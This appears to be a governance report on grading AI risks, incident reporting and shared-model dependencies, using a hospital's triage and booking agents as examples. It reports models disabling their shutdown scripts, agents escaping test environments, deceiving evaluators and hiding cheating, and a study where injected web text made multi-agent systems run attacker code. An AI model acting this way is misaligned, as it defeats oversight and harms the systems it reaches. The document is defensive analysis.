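The hospital could set its booking system to refuse more than ten cancellations an hour from the agent, which would have stopped the runaway agent after 20 seconds. The limit should be in the booking system, not in the agent's own software. TC260's Framework 3.0 mentions reports of models that kept working by altering or disabling the script meant to shut them down. The hospital also needs a way to lift the limit when a clinic closes for a day and the agent has good reason to cancel forty appointments.

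Stopping an agent partway through a task can be dangerous. If it has cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet entered the new one, cutting its access leaves the patient without the drug. The builder should make such changes all-or-nothing, so that the old prescription stays in force until the new one is complete.

One-click control needs someone on duty who can use it without asking permission. At three on a Sunday morning, that person is probably a nurse, and a nurse who expects to be blamed for a false alarm will hesitate. The hospital should put the nurse's authority in writing and promise not to punish honest mistakes. It should also hold night drills to check whether the extra staff who replace the assistant actually arrive.

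Chinese inspectors may ask for proof of such drills. In a notice carried by Yicai, *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026), the public security ministry's cybersecurity bureau describes unused security equipment and unenforced rules as the most common false signs of compliance. Inspectors will give a company no credit for a rule it can't prove it carried out, and may treat the rule as evidence of mismanagement.

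### Incident levels

An assessor grades a system before anything has gone wrong, to decide what protection it needs. An incident level ranks harm that has happened or is under way and determines who must respond. A system's grade can differ widely from the level of an incident involving it. For example, a grade 2 appointment tool could leak ten million records, and a grade 4 triage assistant could fail harmlessly for five minutes.

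Incident levels and risk grades are easy to confuse in Chinese because they share most of their names. The industry ministry's emergency plan for data incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, has four levels based on the extent and degree of harm, with the same names as the top four grades for AI applications.

| Chinese name | As a grade | As an incident level |
|---|---|---|
| 低 (*di*) | 1, low | Not used |
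| 一般 (*yiban*) | 2, moderate | Lowest |
| 较大 (*jiaoda*) | 3, considerable | Second lowest |
| 重大 (*zhongda*) | 4, major | Second highest |
| 特别重大 (*tebie zhongda*) | 5, extremely serious | Highest |

Anyone who writes "major" in a log should therefore say which scale it belongs to.

TC260 has a separate guide (TC260-PG-202515A) for emergency response to security incidents in generative AI services. TC260 opened a two-week consultation on the draft in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, and China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final version to 15 September 2025. The guide covers ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Providers rank an incident by the importance of the service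 and data, the business losses and the harm done. TC260's general guide for AI applications refers organisations to the incident guide for planning their monitoring and emergency response.

For cybersecurity incidents in general, a 2023 draft of the CAC's classification guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*, gives figures for the highest level. They include:

- a complete failure of critical infrastructure for at least six hours
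- disruption to the water, power, heating or transport of more than 10 million people
- a leak of personal information about more than 100 million people
- direct losses of more than 100 million yuan

The CAC may have changed these numbers in the final guide. The examples fit outages and leaks better than bad decisions. A triage assistant that sent ten patients with heart attacks to the routine queue would match none of them, because it would still be running and would have leaked nothing. The hospital should write its own levels for patient harm and use them alongside the official ones.

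Taiwan's *資通安全事件通報應變及演練辦法* (2026) has a useful way to grade outages. An interruption to a non-core system is level 1, the mildest, if service returns within a tolerable time, and level 2 if it doesn't. A hospital could allow four hours for room bookings, but triage would need a much shorter limit, perhaps ten minutes.

### Who must report, and how fast

China's reporting rules, which have applied since 1 November 2025, require operators to report incidents at the top three levels. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025) calls the rules among the more rigorous in Asia. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models instead sorts serious incidents by type of harm. The Chinese entries below follow the translation in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

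| Rules | Case | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Critical infrastructure | 1 hour | The responsible cybersecurity agency and the police |
| China | Central government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours | Their own cyberspace affairs office |
| China | All other operators | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace agency |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
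| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

Chinese agencies then have their own deadlines, including half an hour to inform the national authorities of a critical infrastructure incident at either of the two highest levels.

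The European deadlines are longer partly because the developer has to work out whether its model was involved, and the time is counted from when it learns that it was. A Chinese operator can first report only what happened, where and when, which systems it affected, and what staff have done. It has 24 hours to add the rest, including a first analysis of the causes, and must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Under the European Code, the final report is due within 60 days.

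The cause may still be unknown after 24 hours. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives the opacity of AI systems as one reason AI incidents need their own approach. An operator that doesn't know the cause should write "unknown" instead of guessing, because China increases the penalties if a misleading report leads to significant harm. An operator there that took proper precautions and reported as required may receive a lighter penalty or none.

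Operators must also have contracts that require their cybersecurity and maintenance suppliers to tell them about incidents. A hospital with a four-hour deadline might ask for notice within 30 minutes.

These rules cover ordinary faults as well as attacks, and DLA Piper (2025) lists software defects and natural disasters among the possible causes. But an event counts as an incident only if it has caused harm, so discovering a dangerous weakness doesn't trigger the reporting deadline. A separate Chinese rule gives makers of network products two days to report a flaw in their product to the industry ministry. A flaw in the mathematics behind many products doesn't fit that rule well, since no single company made the mathematics.

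### When agents leave the test environment

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. A United Nations scientific panel published its first brief on 21 September, about the OpenAI case from July. The local Chinese broadcaster 青州广电 reported in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) that the agent broke out of isolation, deceived its evaluators and tried to hide its cheating.

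Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which favours the companies. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real systems. The companies could answer that real-world testing means a deliberate trial, and nobody planned these intrusions. The Commission could point to the Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

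The practical argument for covering such tests is stronger, because a company suffers the same damage when an agent breaks into its systems whether or not the model is on sale. Until a court or legislator settles the question, developers can voluntarily apply the Code's deadlines to their tests. The victim may have to report the incident anyway, as it would in China if the harm reached one of the top three levels.

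### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. According to the companies, they are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics.

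No scheme described so far would have given this discovery a useful grade in advance. TC260 grades an application by its setting, intelligence and scale, but an unreleased model has no users and no setting except a laboratory. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers only working attacks, but a weakness in the mathematics could threaten many systems before anyone has built a working attack. The discovery had no incident level either, because nobody had reported any harm. An assessor who had listed "widely used encryption fails" as a risk would probably have chosen grade 4 or 5 for severity alone, but few organisations would have thought to list it.

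Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first about the encryption flaws their models had found, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States, according to the news outlet The Record. The public learned of it on 2 December, from a joint notice by three federal bodies and a separate one by the National Security Agency (NSA). The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the joint notice described no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if an attack is possible but still expensive. The public had no way to know whether that was the case, and waited three days to hear from the companies.

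Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't reconstruct the real response hour by hour. A developer in the same position could use a schedule like this one.

| Time since discovery | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | Save the model's output, stop the run and treat the result as true | A wrong guess in this direction is easy to reverse |
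| 1 hour | Restrict the output and the model to a few named people | Every copy of the method is another chance of theft |
| 4 hours | Try the attack on a deliberately short key | A real attack should beat known methods even on a small example |
| 12 hours | Block similar requests on other models, including internal ones | Another user could ask the same question |
| 24 hours | Brief the government through a secure channel, even if checks continue | Agencies need time to prepare a warning |
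| 72 hours | Agree on who else to tell, and set a date to review the secrecy | Defenders elsewhere also need time |

Anthropic and OpenAI report that they have taken several of these steps, but they don't say how quickly. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began to add safeguards against similar work. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

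The case for secrecy is that attackers could use a published method at once, while organisations need years to replace their encryption. But secrecy also prevents a hospital from finding out whether its own systems are affected, and it leaves other governments dependent on what the US government chooses to share. The secrecy may not last long, because two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, and they note that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too. A reasonable compromise would be to name the affected algorithms once the largest systems have moved to new encryption, and to keep the methods secret for longer.

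A hospital can act without knowing the algorithms. Attackers may copy encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later, so the urgency depends on how long the data must stay secret. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for quantum computers that works here too. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years it must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an attack is practical. Suppose replacement takes three years and an attack is ten years away. Genetic records that must stay secret for thirty years are already at risk, since 33 is more than 10. A reminder about next week's appointment is not.

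### Provisional grading

Provisional grading means assigning the higher grade as soon as there is a credible sign of danger, then lowering it if the evidence allows. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August, tightening security because it couldn't rule out Critical capability. In a state television interview on Framework 3.0, reposted by 华侨网 (2026), Wen Yuheng similarly describes strengthening safeguards when developers find more risk and relaxing them when they find less. TC260 has not made this a formal procedure.

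A hospital could let any senior clinician or security officer raise a grade alone, but require two people, one from outside the project, to lower it. The hospital should record what evidence would justify lowering the grade. For the triage assistant, that might be 300 new emergency cases with no misses. Emergency testing can gather this evidence. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央广网 that such testing should run alongside periodic assessment throughout a system's life.

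The two people must also confirm or lower the higher grade within a set period, such as 14 days. Without a deadline, busy staff will leave applications at grade 4 for years, and colleagues will become reluctant to report suspicions. The higher grade should not lapse automatically, or a supplier could remove it by delaying the tests.

Under TC260's maturity rule, if the hospital provisionally raises an application from grade 3 to 4, a level 3 supplier no longer qualifies, even though it may be the only company able to repair the fault. The hospital should immediately apply the duties that protect patients, such as human review, but wait for a confirmed grade before replacing the supplier.

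### False alarms and delay

Suppose someone reports that a common way of describing chest pain makes the triage assistant miss 11 per cent of emergencies instead of 1 per cent. Testing the claim will take five days. With 20 emergencies a day, the assistant would miss ten more patients in that time if the report is true. Replacing it with nurses would cost 30,000 yuan. If the hospital is willing to spend 100,000 yuan to prevent one missed emergency, and the nurses are as accurate as the assistant normally is, it should stop the assistant when

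probability that the report is true × 1,000,000 > 30,000

so a 3 per cent chance is enough.

The hospital needs stronger evidence to stop the assistant if the fallback is poor. Suppose hurried nurses miss 3 per cent of emergencies. Stopping the assistant over a false report then means two more missed patients, and the hospital also pays the extra wages. If the report is true, stopping the assistant saves only eight patients. The hospital should therefore stop it only if the report has at least a 23 per cent chance of being true. Practising the fallback lets the hospital act on much weaker evidence.

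Acting on a 3 per cent chance also means about 32 false alarms for every real one. After that many, staff may ignore the next alarm, so the hospital should look for a less disruptive first step than a full stop. One nurse could recheck everyone in the routine queue while the tests continue.

False alarms can do damage outside the organisation too. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin's price rose by about 3 per cent after the joint statement of 5 December and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, although the companies hadn't said whether the weaknesses affect bitcoin. Whoever issues a warning should state what is still unknown, so that people don't have to guess.

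Responding early to an encryption risk wastes less than it seems to, because organisations have to move to the new standards anyway. If a hospital would pay 10 million yuan for an orderly change by 2030 and 12 million for a rushed one in 2027, a false alarm costs it 2 million, and the rush may also introduce faults. The hospital can reduce the extra cost by rushing only the systems that carry genetic and psychiatric records and leaving appointment reminders on the original schedule.

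## Handling risks that spread between systems

The encryption weaknesses of December 2026 could affect many systems at once because those systems rely on the same mathematics. AI applications also share parts, and a hospital's triage assistant, a bank's chatbot and a school's lesson planner may all run on one base model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many systems fail at once because they share a flawed part.

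Harm can spread between AI applications in four ways. A developer may build on a base model that already has a flaw. An attacker may break into a supplier with many customers. An agent may pass a malicious instruction or an error to other agents. Finally, unconnected firms may make the same bad decision because their models are similar.

### Two hundred applications and one flaw

Suppose 200 hospitals each run a triage assistant that has a 1 per cent chance of failing seriously in any year. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 assistants fail each year, whether or not they share a flaw, but a shared flaw changes how the failures are distributed.

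| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that none fail | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | About 1 in 25,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 fail | 0.01²⁰⁰, or practically zero | 1% |

The shared flaw looks safer because nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100. Real systems fall between the two columns. If half of each assistant's risk came from a shared flaw and half from local faults, there would still be a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing all 200 assistants.

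Two separate failures would probably happen in different months, so neighbouring hospitals could lend nurses each time. But if all 200 assistants failed on the same morning, no hospital would have nurses to spare.

Grading the assistants one by one misses the risk that they all fail at once. Each hospital would find that a failure could kill a patient but should happen less than once in ten years, which is grade 3 in the illustrative table used earlier for the hospital agent. The regulator would receive 200 correct forms, all with grade 3. A simultaneous failure could cause many deaths, which makes it grade 4, but no hospital has a reason to assess it. The highest-grade rule doesn't help, because it only picks the highest grade among the forms, and they are all grade 3.

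### Flaws inherited from a base model

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share mistakes. One of their data sets had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, on average across pairs of models. Chance alone would give 33 per cent, since each question had three wrong answers.

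For two of Meta's Llama models, 97 per cent of the shared errors were identical, apparently because one of them, which also handles images, was built on the other. Exam mistakes aren't security flaws, and further training can remove a fault or make it worse. But a developer who adapts a base model should assume that its faults remain until tests show otherwise.

Buyers can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to all but about four of the roughly 3,100 questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A hospital that bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection against wrong answers.

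### A compromised supplier

In August 2025, attackers used an AI chat product called Drift to reach its customers' data. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held access tokens, digital keys that let Drift read customers' Salesforce databases. According to Google's threat intelligence team, the attackers stole these tokens and used them from 8 to at least 18 August to copy customer records, then searched the records for passwords and keys to other systems. Google estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. The victims included Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products.

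The danger from Drift came from its access. A customer that graded it by its task, as a chatbot for sales enquiries, would probably have chosen a low grade. An assessor should therefore ask what an intruder could reach through the supplier, even if the product works perfectly.

### Agents that pass on bad instructions

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this route in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). In the systems they studied, a coordinating agent gives work to specialised agents, such as one that reads web pages and one that runs code. The researchers planted hostile text, which the reading agent found and repeated in its report. This led the coordinator to have the code-running agent run the attacker's code.

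When the agents used GPT-4o, the web attacks succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the coordinator. GPT-4o is an older model, and these rates may not apply to newer ones. The attacks also worked when the individual agents could resist such instructions or refused harmful tasks, so an assessor who tested each agent only separately could pass them all and approve an unsafe system.

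Whether a bad instruction spreads widely depends on a simple product:

New agents affected by each agent = agents it contacts × chance that each one accepts the instruction

If each affected agent passes an instruction to three others and 40 per cent accept it, each one affects 1.2 more on average, and the number of newly affected agents grows at each step. At 30 per cent, the average is 0.9 and the instruction eventually stops spreading. A hospital could reduce the number of contacts by letting the agent that reads referral letters contact only the booking system, or reduce the acceptance rate by having that agent send a date and a department code instead of free text.

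Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs warns, under B6 in its list of risks, that agents may set each other off in a chain reaction that neither developers nor users expected. One of its examples of severe harm is a series of service failures that is hard to stop. But regulators complete the ministry's form separately for each use. A booking agent and a pharmacy agent could each look harmless on its own form, and neither form would cover what happens when the two exchange messages.

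### Firms that make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 models from five companies rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. Up to 20 employers advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers had picked interviewees at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent received none.

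Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the models' agreement on them may have been correct. But the models also shared errors, and for typical models from different companies, the differences between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. If one model underrates an applicant, other employers' models will therefore often underrate them too, even if the employers never consult each other.

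*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so part of the gap may be due to the questions. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

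(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

Consulting three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only 15 per cent of the variance, whereas consulting three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53 per cent.

Voting among models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 per cent, but voting couldn't show which one. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made their errors independently, their majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

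The problem may grow as models improve, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Faults in the exam could explain part of this. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error.

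Shared errors also weaken tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would have made. An assessor who uses a model this way should have people mark a sample of the same answers, then adjust the model's marks for any difference.

### Framework 2.0 on open-source models

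TC260 already mentioned in Framework 1.0 that defects can pass from a foundation model to products built on it, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. In Framework 2.0, TC260 warned that defects in open-source models can spread and grow as others adapt them, and that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models.

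They find the countermeasure "unsatisfying" because TC260 says only that assessment of how flaws spread should be strengthened, not who should do it or what they should do if they find a flaw. A base-model developer could reasonably think this was its customers' job, while the customers thought it was the developer's.

The criticism is fair of that countermeasure but less fair of the framework as a whole. Geopolitechs lists other measures in Framework 2.0 that would help, including vulnerability checks on outside tools, a way to return to an earlier version, and shared risk databases. These would let a hospital find a flaw and undo an update, but not identify which of its applications contain the flawed model.

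### What the scale factor misses

Scale, one of Framework 2.0's three grading factors, reflects how risk spreads between systems only when many people use the same application and the assessor counts them all. For example, a supplier that sells a triage assistant to 200 hospitals can grade it for all 200 sites and see the danger of a simultaneous failure.

Grading applications by scale alone can miss risks that spread through shared parts or connections. For example, 200 assistants from different suppliers, each used in one hospital, would all count as small even if they ran on the same base model. An agent with ten users may also get a low grade even if it can send instructions to a thousand other agents. An assessor can fix both problems by also counting the applications that share each important part and the systems that each application can instruct.

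### Adoption and benefits of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest to remedy because once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can publish a better version but can't delete the copies they already have or make anyone switch.

Open-weight models are widely used. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up 17.1 per cent of downloads and models from American developers 15.8 per cent. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one copy may serve many people or none.

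More recent evidence is less exact. Chan writes in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* that Chinese companies overwhelmingly dominate open models in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models?* reports that people around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models in their work. It also reports that officials in Beijing evidently considered the open release of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, an acceptable risk. China introduced export controls on AI this autumn, but Concordia AI, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, doesn't expect them to end open releases.

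Open-weight models are popular for good reasons. They are free to deploy and customise, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. A hospital can run one on its own computers, so patient records stay in the building and the model doesn't change without notice.

Open weights also reduce dependence on one supplier. Scientific American reports that Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July so that other companies could host the model too.

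Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model far more closely than a closed one. Kim and colleagues could link shared errors to a common architecture in open models because the developers had published the details. They couldn't do this consistently for the other models, many of which are proprietary. But outsiders can't tell from the parameters what was in the training data, and Longpre and colleagues found that developers of open models are becoming less transparent about it.

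### A register of dependencies

A dependency register lists the parts that each application needs. A hospital's register might look like this.

| Application | Base model | Who runs the model | What it can reach | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage assistant | Model M, version 2 | The supplier | Patient records | Four extra nurses |
| Medication agent | Model M, modified copy | The hospital | Patient records, drug orders | Doctors write orders and nurses check them |
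| Letter translator | Model N | A cloud company | Letters only | Human translators |

The register shows that a flaw in model M could stop both triage and medication orders, and that both fallbacks need nurses on the same day. The hospital could easily miss this overlap if different managers had planned the fallbacks separately.

A regulator could combine the registers of all 200 hospitals and count how many depend on model M. Taiwan's inventory form has a line for the type of technology, such as a large language model, but none for the model's name or version. Adding a line for those details would turn the inventory into a basic register. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft of US federal guidance, makes the security of AI components one of its three focus areas.

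Unmodified open-weight models are easy to register because a digital fingerprint of the file identifies an exact copy. Further training changes the fingerprint, and a supplier may sell the modified copy under a new name. The regulator could then compare the models' mistakes. If two supposedly unrelated models chose the same wrong answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both failed, the regulator should ask the suppliers where the models came from.

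A combined register would also show an attacker which part to target. Each hospital should therefore see only its own entries, and the regulator should protect the full register at least as strictly as the most sensitive system it lists.

### Grading the shared part

A shared component should have a grade at least as high as its most serious use. If a game studio uses model M in a grade 1 application, a bank in a grade 3 application and a hospital in a grade 4 application, model M is grade 4. The regulator should also consider what would happen if every application failed together:

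Component grade = the higher of (highest grade of any use, grade of all uses failing at once)

This would solve the problem of the 200 triage assistants. Each would keep its grade of 3, but their shared model would be grade 4. Under TC260's maturity rule, the model's developer would then need a rating of at least 4, if the rule covered developers of base models.

The objection is that one hospital's choice could impose heavy costs on everyone else. A small team that gives its model away may not be able to afford grade 4 tests, which the game studio doesn't need. It would be fairer to apply the expensive duties only to serious uses and to whoever profits from them. The hospital's supplier would then pay for the tests, and the studio could continue as before.

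The same arrangement works for open-weight models, whose developers don't know all their users and can't supervise them. But it doesn't address dangers that exist as soon as anyone has the parameters, such as help with a weapon, which need a decision before release. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Moonshot scheduled ten days between unveiling Kimi K3 and publishing its parameters. Outside testers could use such a period, although ten days is short for a thorough test.

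### Notice to downstream users

Anyone who finds a flaw in a shared part should tell the people who depend on it. A useful notice names the affected versions, explains how to check for the flaw, and gives a temporary safeguard. Where there is a chain of suppliers, contracts can require these notices, and each supplier should have a deadline for passing them on. If four companies each take three days to pass on a warning, a hospital at the end of the chain hears about it after twelve days.

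A supplier that runs its own service can cut off access as well as warn customers. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's access tokens, which ended that route into every customer's Salesforce data. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off copies that others run, and has no complete list of users. Suppose 140 of the 200 hospitals use model M through its developer's service and 60 run their own copies. The developer could fix the flaw for the 140 in a day. If the warning reached 40 of the other 60 and 30 of those installed the new version within a month, 30 hospitals would still have the flaw.

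A register would let the regulator contact all 60. Industry bodies could also help. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that they can send incident reports and other shareable knowledge to buyers and security companies. The regulator should warn hospitals privately first if it can, because attackers would also learn from a public notice which old copies to look for.

### Limits on concentration

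A regulator could also limit how many critical applications depend on one model. Suppose it divided the 200 hospitals equally among four models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of a failure that affects all its hospitals. An average of two hospitals a year would still fail. The chance of losing all 200 would fall from 1 per cent to one in 100 million, but the chance of losing at least 50 would rise from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. Dividing the hospitals makes sense if the health service can cope with losing 50 at once but not 200.

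The benefit depends on the four models having different flaws. If half of each model's risk came from a flaw that all four shared, the chance of losing all 200 would still be about 0.5 per cent. The regulator should therefore compare the models' errors before counting them as separate, even if four different companies make them.

Limits can also do more harm than good if the alternatives are worse. Suppose 200 hospitals use the best model and each sees 20 emergencies a day. The best model misses 1 per cent of them and the next best misses 1.5 per cent. Moving 100 of the hospitals to the weaker model would cause ten extra missed emergencies a day, or 3,650 a year. A day-long failure in which the best model missed every emergency at all 200 hospitals would affect 4,000 patients. If such a failure had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would affect an average of 40 patients a year.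 The hospitals would do far better to keep the best model and practise working without it.

Open weights make it easier to limit dependence on a company, because several hosts can run the same model and a hospital can switch between them. They don't reduce dependence on the model itself, since every host's copy would have the same flaw. A regulator can still limit how many emergency departments rely on a model, even though it can't limit how many people download it. A sensible limit would apply only to new purchases where another model performs about as well and hospitals have no fallback that works when every assistant stops at once.
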